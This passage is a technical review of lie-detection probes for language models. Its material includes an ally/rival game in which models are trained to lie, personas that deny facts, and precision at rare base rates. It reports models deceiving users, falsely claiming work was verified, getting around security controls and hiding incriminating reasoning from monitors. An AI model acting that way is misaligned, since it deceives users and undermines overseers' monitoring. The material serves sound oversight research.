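Features that help determine the label in combination with other features are hard to remove. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that balancing the training data made irrelevant punctuation harder to read from a language model's representations. Word overlap between two sentences, which is one of these features, stayed as easy to read as before.

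Schwartz and Stanovsky still consider balancing useful because it removes some spurious correlations. It can remove more if the experimenter assigns features at random. Suppose speaker, topic and polarity each have two equally common values and vary independently of each other and of truth. Then the exclusive-or of truth with one or more of them is uncorrelated with truth, apart from chance deviations of about 3% in 1,000 statements. This works only for features that someone thought to vary. If a feature b is constant, truth and its exclusive-or with b have the same value for every training statement, so it is impossible to determine from those statements and their labels which of the two a probe has learned.

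## Probes that track obedience to an instruction

When someone asks a model for a fact, a true reply obeys the request and a false one disobeys it. A probe trained only on such replies can't separate truth from obedience, because the two have the same label in every example. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for complete agreement between two labels, and studies it with a game in which a language model is supposed to tell the truth to allies and lie to rivals.

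### A game with four labels

The system prompt states a secret value, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be the model's ally or its rival, asks for the value, and gives a code for answering with a single letter. In this example, the code is L for 0 and K for 1. The letters and their meanings change from trial to trial.

| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
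| Truth | The flag's value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The truth for an ally, its opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | The letter that encodes the prescribed answer | K | L |
| Actual answer | The model's letter, decoded | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The changing code keeps the letter nearly uncorrelated with the prescribed answer, but the truth and the prescribed answer still agree on every ally trial. This is because the prescribed answer is the exclusive-or of the truth and the speaker's role, and the role is the same in every ally trial. Similarly, the speaker was always the same when Marks trained probes only on Alice's statements.

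A probe trained on ally trials to detect truth is therefore identical to one trained to detect the prescribed answer, and more ally trials can't show whether it tracks truth or the prescribed answer.

On rival trials the labels are opposites. Let S₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the flag is 1, and S₀ its score on one where the flag is 0. Counting ties as half,

AUROC for the truth = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

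AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(S₀ > S₁) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

The probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer add up to 1, because one score in each pair compared must be higher unless they tie. A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu confirmed the sum to within rounding error in 751 combinations of model and layer, but this only checks the code, since the result follows from the labels.

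Jayabahu claims that when a truth probe scores below chance on a deceptive model, the low score alone doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Two earlier studies reported AUROCs of about 0.37 for deception probes, one after reinforcement learning and one under deceptive prompts. Jayabahu doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused those results.

The same algebra limits what probes fitted separately under each instruction can show. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told Llama-3.1-8B to assess statements incorrectly. Its answers then matched the truth for 10% of affirmative statements, compared with 97% under an instruction to be truthful. Probes could predict the model's answer under either instruction. But if nearly every answer is the reverse of the truth, predicting the answer is almost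 the same task as predicting the truth with the labels swapped, so a probe's success doesn't show which one it detects.

### Fitting on allies and rivals together

Once the training data include rivals, the prescribed answer is no longer always the true one. Jayabahu compared probes fitted on ally trials alone with probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Some of the models had only an instruction to deceive rivals. Others had learned to do so through reinforcement learning, which gave 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, with penalties for lying to an ally or telling a rival the truth.

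The table gives AUROCs for the truth on rival trials, at the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
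| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs, in which the ally-fitted probe scored between 0.000 and 0.010. Only Gemma learned the game with the original training recipe. That recipe also gave an average of 0.25 points per trial for lying to everyone, which may have hindered the other models.

The last two models give the same answer whatever the flag's true value. This Llama model tells every rival that the flag is 1, and the Mistral model tells every rival that it is 0. Each is therefore wrong about half the time, which makes it look like a partial deceiver when it isn't. For this reason, Jayabahu recommends reporting deception rates separately for each true value.

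The ally-fitted probes don't invert on these two models, even though the prescribed answer is still the opposite of the truth on every rival trial. This may be because the probes' directions combine the truth with the answer that the model is about to give. If a model gives every rival the same answer, only the truth varies, so it would determine the ranking. If a model always lies to rivals, the two parts conflict, and the stronger one would determine the ranking. Jayabahu doesn't report how the same probe scores against the prescribed answer and the actual one on trials where the model errs, which would separate the two.

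Two other findings fit this explanation. In the reward-trained Gemma model, probes fitted on allies still rank rival trials correctly at layer 16 of 42 but fail from about layer 24, closer to where the model produces its answer. In four reward-trained models, the direction fitted on allies alone and the direction fitted on both roles have a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer. If truth and answer have perpendicular directions, the answer is about 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong as the truth, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

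The direction fitted on both roles predicts truth best but has less influence on what the model says. Jayabahu steered the instructed Gemma model at layer 32 and counted truthful answers to rivals when the flag was 1. Steering along the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while steering along the direction fitted on both roles moved it only between 37% and 52%. Since every trial got the same push, the steering may have biased the model towards answering 1, so this doesn't show that the model uses either direction to represent truth.

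### More data and a stated answer

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes fitted on both roles had 700 training examples and those fitted only on the ally role had about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare them with equal numbers of examples. The difference in size probably matters little, since no number of extra ally trials could separate the two labels. The need for labelled lies is a bigger practical problem, because a developer may not have caught the model lying yet.

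The most important limitation is that the prompt states the flag's value, so a perfect score may only mean that the final activation retains a copy of the prompt, not that the model worked out a belief for itself. The probe fitted on both roles can decode the flag by layer 4 in the reward-trained Gemma model.

Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to infer the value. The prompt gives the lengths of two queues, P and Q, and a rule, for instance that the value is 1 if P is shorter than Q. The rule is sometimes reversed, so the value depends on both the rule and which queue is longer. In the instructed Gemma model, each of these could be decoded perfectly at layers 8 and 16, while a truth probe fitted on both roles was at chance. By layer 24 the truth probe reached 1.000, which suggests that it was detecting the result of a computation rather than a copied token.

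However, none of the models tested on this version lied reliably. In one run, the instructed Gemma model lied to 55% of rivals and gave 73% of allies the correct answer. Three attempts to train a model to play this version by reinforcement learning also failed. So it is still unknown whether truth would be as easy to recover from a model that consistently lies about something it has inferred.

The queue task also showed that a probe can learn the wrong feature when the rule is constant in training. When every training prompt used the "more than" rule, a probe could succeed just by detecting which queue was longer. Its AUROC on prompts with the opposite rule was 0.000 at layers 16 and 20.

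### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare prompts, models or stages of training often fit a new probe for each condition. If the scores differ, either the model's activations or the probe's direction may have changed. To separate the two, Jayabahu fitted one probe to Llama-3.1-8B on ally trials under a reference instruction for dealing with rivals, then used it, unchanged, to score the trials under 14 other such instructions. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. For comparison, Jayabahu also refitted a probe on the ally trials for each of those 14 instructions.

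The frozen probe's AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes' ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted scores alone could suggest that some wordings make the model hide the truth. The largest gap was under the most forceful instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified held-out ally trials perfectly.

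Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread in scores. Under two of the instructions, it lied to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across the 12 pairs of instructions with similar rates of lying, the refitted probes' scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's scores differed by a median of 0.025 across the 10 pairs with available scores.

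These results depend on the choice of reference. Jayabahu froze a probe from an instruction under which a refitted probe already scored 0.998, so it was one of the fits that happened to follow the truth. Freezing the probe that scored 0.080 might have made the truth look absent under several instructions, but Jayabahu didn't test other references.

A frozen probe can also fail when the task changes. In a reward-trained Gemma model, probes fitted on both roles in the flag game scored as low as 0.282 on the queue task, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted scores side by side.

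### When the labels agree only most of the time

Developers often train deception probes on pairs of instructions, one asking the model to be honest and one asking it to deceive. The label records which instruction the model received, although the intended target is whether it lied. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two agree:

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of trials on which the model lies under each instruction. The labels agree when the model doesn't lie under the honest instruction or does lie under the deceptive one. The formula includes only trials on which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, with an equal number of trials for each instruction.

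A Gemma model obeyed both instructions on every trial, so the agreement between instruction and behavior was 100%. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, for an agreement of 78.5%. When Gemma was given only a gentle hint that it might consider deceiving, it lied on 3.8% of trials, so the agreement was 51.9%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

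Some published methods insert a prewritten reply after the instruction instead of letting the model write one. Jayabahu tried this with replies that didn't state the flag's value and therefore contained no lie. Probes still distinguished which instruction preceded the reply, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.95 on held-out instruction wordings. A high score in such a setup is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies.

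Two labels can also agree without any instruction. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer mathematics and film questions, then asked each model whether its own answer was correct. The model's judgement usually matches the facts, so Lu looked at cases where the model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. Difference-of-means directions fitted on one topic, using only correct and incorrect as labels, ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in all eight tests on the other topic. As with the wrong answers about popular subjects, this is a failure if the probe is meant to check facts, but not necessarily if it is meant to detect lies.

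### Personas that deny facts

Role-play brings truth and obedience into conflict outside such small games, since a model told to play a flat-earther obeys by saying something false. Sturgeon and colleagues reported that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it said but had little effect on its internal representation of truth. However, they probed statements in the user's message rather than ones the model had written. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on falsehoods that models wrote in character.

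Von Klinski and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answer 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona that denies the relevant fact, which gave 8,916 answers. The 15 personas include a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They kept only questions on which the assistant agrees with the facts.

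At first, every true answer came after the assistant system prompt and every false answer came after a persona system prompt, so a probe that detected only the persona would have scored 1.000. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this cue by placing both answers to each question under the same persona prompt.

This removes one confound but makes two others correlate negatively with truth. Under the persona prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one, and giving it violates the instruction to play the role. In the original answers, by contrast, the true answer had the higher log probability in about 83% of pairs.

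A probe might also have trouble with any text that the model didn't produce under the prompt that precedes it. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the assistant prompt. Seven of the nine earlier probe versions they tested on Llama then scored higher than under the persona prompt, so inserting text can't be the main problem.

### Three tests with truth on the unpopular side

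Von Klinski and colleagues built three further datasets, each setting truth against one possible confound.

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that gives points for false answers. After 16 rounds of mostly false answers, a false answer is more likely than a true one in every example.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with this belief.
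- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a number in square brackets. For the sum 7 + 6, the true answer is (13), which breaks the rule, and the false answer is [11], which follows it. In other examples the required brackets are round.

The next table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for six of the earlier probe versions and a new one.

| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
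|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
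| The single question "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier versions scored below 0.4 on compliance. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked answers the wrong way round on the original prompts and on persona belief, so it is hardly a success.

The probe trained on statements in chat form may have scored low because the user in its training data asks the model to state a fact, so every false statement also disobeys the user. Truth and the prescribed answer agree in the same way on every ally trial. But the user's request can't be the whole explanation, because a version trained on bare statements, with no request, scored even lower. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest makes falsehood a kind of disobedience. The model may also treat a wrong bracket as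 an error, much as it treats a wrong country, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

The perfect scores in the likelihood test column are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because the quiz gives the factually correct answer before each reply. A probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches that answer.

### Training on answers that break the instruction

Von Klinski and colleagues repaired the probe by adding training examples in which obedience requires a false answer. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. All three models assigned more than 99% probability to the obedient false reply.

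These questions make up a third of the training data. The other two thirds are affirmative and negated statements about cities, translations and chemical elements, where the true reply is also the obedient one. A difference of means would therefore keep a third of the obedience component. Von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which can reduce that component further, just as it can reduce the association component when some statements are negated.

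The new probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all three tests on Llama and at least 0.988 on both Gemma models. When both answers were given under the persona prompt, it scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. The hardest personas were fictional. On Gemma 3, the probe scored only 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard, perhaps because the training text describes that world in so much detail that its facts are entangled with real ones.

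The added questions don't account for all of the improvement. Von Klinski and colleagues changed an older truth probe one step at a time, again on Llama.

| Version | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Bare statements, end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in chat form, end-of-turn token | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With instruction-conflicting questions | 0.976 | 1.000 |

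Most of the gain on personas came from reading a different token, the marker at the end of the reply. The added questions produced nearly all of the gain on compliance. They seem to matter more on Gemma 4, where, under the shared persona prompt, the probe trained on statements in chat form scored 0.215 and the new probe scored 0.988.

### Objections to the tests and the repair

Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three tests are not surprising, because they designed the training data to remove these confounds. The persona answers are a more independent test, since none of them were in the training data. But the shared persona prompt also sets truth against likelihood and compliance, so a good score there doesn't show that the new probe would withstand a confound nobody has thought of.

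Reliance on obedience may contribute to the earlier probes' failures on personas, but the compliance score doesn't predict which probes will fail. Across the nine versions of these probes on Llama, the correlation between the compliance score and the score under the shared persona prompt is only about 0.06. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt has one of the best persona scores, 0.901, but the worst compliance score, 0.032.

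The clearest counterexample is the "Did you lie?" probe from Cooney and colleagues, which uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question. On Gemma 4, it scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find.

One possible explanation is the point of view from which the model answers the follow-up question. A flat-earther would be lying if they called the Earth round, but not if they called it flat. On Llama, the probe's AUROC for the same answers rose from 0.328 under the persona prompts to 0.991 under the assistant prompt, which fits this idea. Its success on the persona belief test fits less well, though one odd belief about arithmetic may not be enough to put a model in character. Cooney and colleagues also trained probes with questions about whether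 the answer was honest or truthful, and these probes had a median balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the original. Those questions also call for the speaker's own verdict, so the probes may well have the same weakness.

Researchers also disagree about which answers a lie detector should flag. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled its true statements as lies because they contradicted what the user expected. Von Klinski and colleagues label a true answer honest even when it breaks the instruction. These labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 1 under one definition would score 0 under the other. A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets did well on both ordinary truths and the dishonest-person statements. Since the label for a true statement flips between those two sets, the probe can't have relied on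 literal truth alone. A feature such as meeting the user's expectation would match the labels in both.

The confound in some lies is their wording rather than the instruction. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. They built several detectors from the difference between deceptive and honest personas. When they compared only lies and honest replies that both read exactly "I do not know the answer", these detectors did no better at the model's middle layer than random directions could.

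## Rare lies and statements that are neither true nor false

Most tests of lie detectors contain about as many lies as honest answers, and every statement in them is either true or false. In actual use, lies would probably be much rarer, and some statements would be about things on which the model has no information.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose that a share p of all answers are lies, and that a detector flags a share r of the lies (its recall) and a share f of the honest answers (its false positive rate). Flagged lies then make up r·p of all answers and flagged honest answers make up f·(1 − p), so

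precision = r·p / [r·p + f·(1 − p)]

The table applies this to a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Share of lies | Lies flagged per million answers | Honest answers flagged per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

In the last row, the detector raises 10,890 alarms per million answers, of which 9,990 are false, and misses 100 of the 1,000 lies. Its AUROC and balanced accuracy are the same in every row.

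When lies are this rare, precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision from 8% to 9%, while halving the false positive rate would lift it to 15%. A precision of 90% would require a false positive rate of about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is that low, one would have to test it on about 30,000 honest answers and get no false positives.

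Whether 8% is too low depends on how the alarms are used. The detector saves a lot of work for a person who checks every alarm, since they find one lie per 12 answers read, against one per 1,000 when reading at random. But an alarm alone doesn't justify concluding that a particular answer is a lie, because about 11 in 12 alarms are false. A second detector with the same error rates would raise precision to 89% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but two probes that rely on the same confound will tend to make the same mistakes.

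As in *Social Priors*, a probe can have a high AUROC but low recall at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents using tools. At a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task). At a threshold that flags 1%, it caught 18.9%. The ratio of recall to false positive rate therefore fell from 28 to 19, although stricter thresholds usually make alarms more trustworthy.

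Recall is also per trajectory, while the false positive rate is per turn. If one flagged turn were enough to flag a trajectory, and turns were independent, an honest 20-turn trajectory would have a 33% chance of being flagged at the 2% threshold.

### Setting the threshold

Cooney and colleagues set the threshold of each trained detector so that it flagged 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. This method requires no examples of lies, but it keeps the false positive rate at 1% only if honest answers in deployment score like the Alpaca replies. If honest scores were normally distributed and half a standard deviation higher in deployment, the false positive rate would rise to 3.4%. With 90% recall and one lie per thousand answers, precision would then be below 3%.

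Cooney and colleagues found a calibration error in what they call the Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The error shows how much the details of calibration matter. The method as described averages the probe's scores over the tokens of each reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The released code instead pooled the tokens of all the replies and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their individual scores.

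Correcting the code lowered recall sharply, although one would expect it to raise recall. Single tokens vary more than averages over many tokens, so a threshold set on pooled tokens should be stricter and catch fewer lies. Differences in reply length could explain the drop, though nobody seems to have checked. Suppose that 97 of 100 replies have 200 tokens each and ordinary scores, while the other three have only two tokens each and high scores. Only 6 of the 19,406 tokens are then high, so the 99th percentile of the tokens stays in the ordinary range. But 3% of the replies have high averages, so a threshold that flags only 1% of replies has to be much higher.

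According to Cooney and colleagues, the earlier paper had itself noted that recall varied widely with small changes such as the choice of layer.

### What balanced accuracy leaves out

Cooney and colleagues tested the corrected Apollo probe, their own "Did you lie?" probe and two other detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered each trivia question once under a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once under a prompt that encouraged lying, so about half of the test answers are lies.

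They also trained 13 models to conceal something. One kind, for example, uses its belief that the user is a woman when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The next table gives the range of balanced accuracies across the ordinary models, then the median scores on prompted lies and on the lies of the models trained to conceal.

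| Detector | Range, ordinary models | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.64–0.95 | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.68–0.93 | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.74–0.94 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

A fourth detector, another language model that reads the suspect model's reasoning, scored from 0.52 to 0.99 on the ordinary models and reached 0.82 on the trained ones. The 0.82 overstates the detector's ability because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

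All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. But users can't rely on this trend to choose a detector for a given model. On Gemma 4 31B, the Apollo probe scored 0.95 and the "Did you lie?" probe 0.68. The ranking can also differ for other kinds of lie, as the tests with personas showed.

Balanced accuracy gives two rates equal weight, even though one matters much more than the other when lies are rare. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy over the ordinary models was 0.84, and each row of the following table describes a hypothetical detector with that same score.

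| Recall | False positive rate | Precision, 1 lie in 100 | Precision, 1 lie in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.1% | 0.1% | 87% | 41% |
| 69% | 1% | 41% | 6% |
| 78% | 10% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 84% | 16% | 5% | 0.5% |

A user who knows only the balanced accuracy can't tell these detectors apart. Training choices can even improve balanced accuracy while making a detector worse at strict thresholds. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared two ways of choosing which examples to label in gamma-ray telescope data. Labelling the examples closest to the classifier's boundary, rather than examples chosen at random, raised balanced accuracy by 1.12 percentage points but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 3.20 points.

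A probe can also have a balanced accuracy near chance even though its scores carry some signal. On the trained models, the Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance for lies and honest answers, that AUROC and a false positive rate of exactly 1% would give a recall of 8.5% and a balanced accuracy of 0.54, so 0.52 is about what a weak signal produces at a strict threshold. The "Did you lie?" probe had the same AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65, so it may well have flagged more than 1% of the honest answers.

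Wrong labels limit how low a measured false positive rate can be. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model recheck an existing lie-detection dataset built from multiple-choice questions, its labels differed from the originals on 13% of the samples labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies. If the 13% were all actually lies, even a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 13%.

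Recall may not carry over to real use either, because most lies in test sets were requested by researchers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector on lies that models told without being instructed to. At its usual threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle, but users are also least likely to notice subtle lies unaided. With 9% recall, a 1% false positive rate and one lie per thousand statements, fewer than 1% of flagged statements would be lies.

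### How often deployed models lie

Calculating a probe's precision in use requires a base rate, and no published figure quite provides one. The most relevant figures come from OpenAI's simulations of deployment. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. They forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5, and about 30% less misreporting of completed work.

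These are relative changes. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the simulated rates with those in the model's actual traffic. They differed by a median factor of 1.5. If a user's estimate of one lie in a thousand were off by that factor, the precision of the detector in the first table could be as low as 6% or as high as 12%.

A second simulation used coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the longest bar in the resulting chart showed 0.251% of tasks. This isn't a rate of lying, because OpenAI's chart concentrates on serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data and getting around security controls, while the system card describes most overclaiming as low in severity. But some of the incidents were lies by any definition. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol knowingly made the false claim in a research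 draft that an equation had been computed and verified.

Measuring a low rate with an imperfect judge is difficult for the same reason as detecting rare lies. The judge flags a share of answers equal to r·p + f·(1 − p), where p is the true rate, r is the judge's recall, and f is its false positive rate. Suppose the judge flags 0.25% of answers and has 90% recall. If its false positive rate is zero, the true rate is 0.28%. If its false positive rate is 0.2%, the true rate is 0.06%. A much better estimate would require knowing the false positive rate to within less than 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI acknowledges that its judge for fabricated facts has relatively low precision.

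The rate also changes from model to model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months after the earlier card, reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. The card presents this as better alignment and supports it with other tests. But it also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, so some of the drop may be because a monitor that reads the reasoning missed more misbehaviour.

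Because of this uncertainty, users are better served by precision reported over a range of base rates, such as one lie in 100 to one in 10,000. OpenAI uses its deception tests on representative prompts mainly to check whether a new model is worse than the last. This comparison is easier than estimating a rate because the judge's errors partly cancel when the same judge scores both models.

### Statements about places that don't exist

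The share of statements that are neither true nor false changes along with the share of lies. For a language model, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is neither, because both names are invented. A probe with only two labels has to label it true or false unless someone adds an option to abstain.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built three datasets that include statements that are neither true nor false. The datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words, and each has affirmative and negated statements. The "neither" statements use invented names. The researchers generated these from letter sequences that are common in real names, then searched databases and the web to check that the names didn't exist. Of 500 generated city names, 219 passed this check. The "neither" statements make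 up 24% of the city data, 14% of the medical data and 41% of the word data.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three of their probes learned only from true and false statements: a difference-of-means probe, the two-direction classifier from *Truth is Universal*, and a probe based on principal components. To let these probes abstain, they added conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out labelled examples to turn a score into a set of plausible labels. They counted the answer as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". The probes still often confidently labelled "neither" statements as true or false.

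A one-dimensional example shows why abstaining doesn't solve the problem. Suppose true statements score around +1 and false ones around −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the label sets must include the right label for 90% of each class, scores above 0.36 get "true", scores below −0.36 get "false", and those in between get neither label. Even if the "neither" statements are centred exactly on zero with the same spread, 47% of them fall outside this middle range and receive a confident label. If unfamiliar names lower their average score to −0.5, the share rises to 65%. The 90% guarantee still holds, because it covers only statements that are true or false.

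Such errors add to the false alarms that lower a probe's precision when lies are rare. Suppose a probe looks for falsehoods among 1,000 statements, of which 790 are true, 10 are false and 200 concern things the model knows nothing about. If it classifies all the true and false statements correctly but labels half of the other 200 "false", it raises 110 alarms, of which only 10 are correct, so its precision is 9%.

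A statement about a city that doesn't exist could reasonably be labeled "false", though philosophers have long disagreed about whether such statements are false or lack a truth value. If they are false, their negations are true, so a probe consistent with this view would label affirmative and negated "neither" statements differently. Scoring the two groups separately would show whether a binary probe does this or just responds to something about unfamiliar names.

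Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also asked the models directly, giving each statement as a multiple-choice question, but the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often.

### A probe with three verdicts

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed their own probe, called sAwMIL, to read all the tokens of a statement instead of only the last. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia", and the best token to read may vary. They therefore used multiple-instance learning, in which labels belong to a group of examples (here, the tokens of one statement) and not to its individual members. For a verdict such as "true", training works like this:

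1. Fit a linear classifier to whole statements, on the assumption that at least one token in each true statement carries the signal and no token in the others does.
2. Score the tokens of the true statements. Keep those that score highest and also belong to the part that settles the matter, such as "Latvia", and treat all other tokens as negatives.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to these individual tokens.

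The researchers trained one such classifier for each of the three verdicts, combined their scores into probabilities, and added conformal prediction. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares predicted with actual classes and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Averaged over models and datasets, sAwMIL scored well above the binary probes and transferred better to the other two datasets. It also kept its performance when applied to whole statements, while the binary probes' performance fell a lot.

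The comparison with the binary probes is somewhat uneven because only sAwMIL had seen "neither" statements in training. An ordinary three-class linear classifier on the last token did about as well as sAwMIL there, which suggests that much of the gain came from the third class. sAwMIL's more elaborate training seems to help mainly with whole statements and transfer.

The classifiers for "true" and "false" did not point in opposite directions, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites. But a third class can produce this result even when truth lies on a single axis. For example, true statements could lie at +1 on that axis and false ones at −1, with an equal number of "neither" statements three units from the midpoint, at a right angle to the axis. The difference of means between true statements and all the rest is then perpendicular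 to the one between false statements and all the rest.

They also pushed activations along each probe's direction just before the deciding word, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the right word than the probability of a random word. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL, 0.411 for the classifier from *Truth is Universal* and 0.155 for the difference of means. A binary probe's direction can therefore affect the model's answers about as much as sAwMIL's, even if the probe misjudges statements that are neither true nor false.

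The bigger worry is that invented names are a confound, like those found in other datasets. They appear in every "neither" statement and in no true or false one, so a probe could recognise the third class by unfamiliar names alone, without detecting that the model lacks support for the claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call these statements stand-ins that need further validation, and suggest testing with facts from after a model's training. Statements that place a real city in an invented country would also help.

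Conformal prediction also depends on the class mix. The standard form guarantees coverage on average over data like the calibration set. In the medical data, 14% of statements are "neither". With that mix, prediction sets that include the right label for 97% of true and false statements but only 50% of "neither" statements would satisfy a 90% guarantee. If half of the statements in use were "neither", coverage would fall to about 73%. Calibrating each class separately avoids this.

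### Relabelling the third class

Anyone training a probe to separate "true" from "not true" has to decide how to label statements about fiction and unknown names. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice matters. They trained the sAwMIL probe with only the factually true statements labelled true. Then they moved one group of "neither" statements to the true side, retrained, and counted the held-out true statements that the old probe had accepted but the new one rejected.

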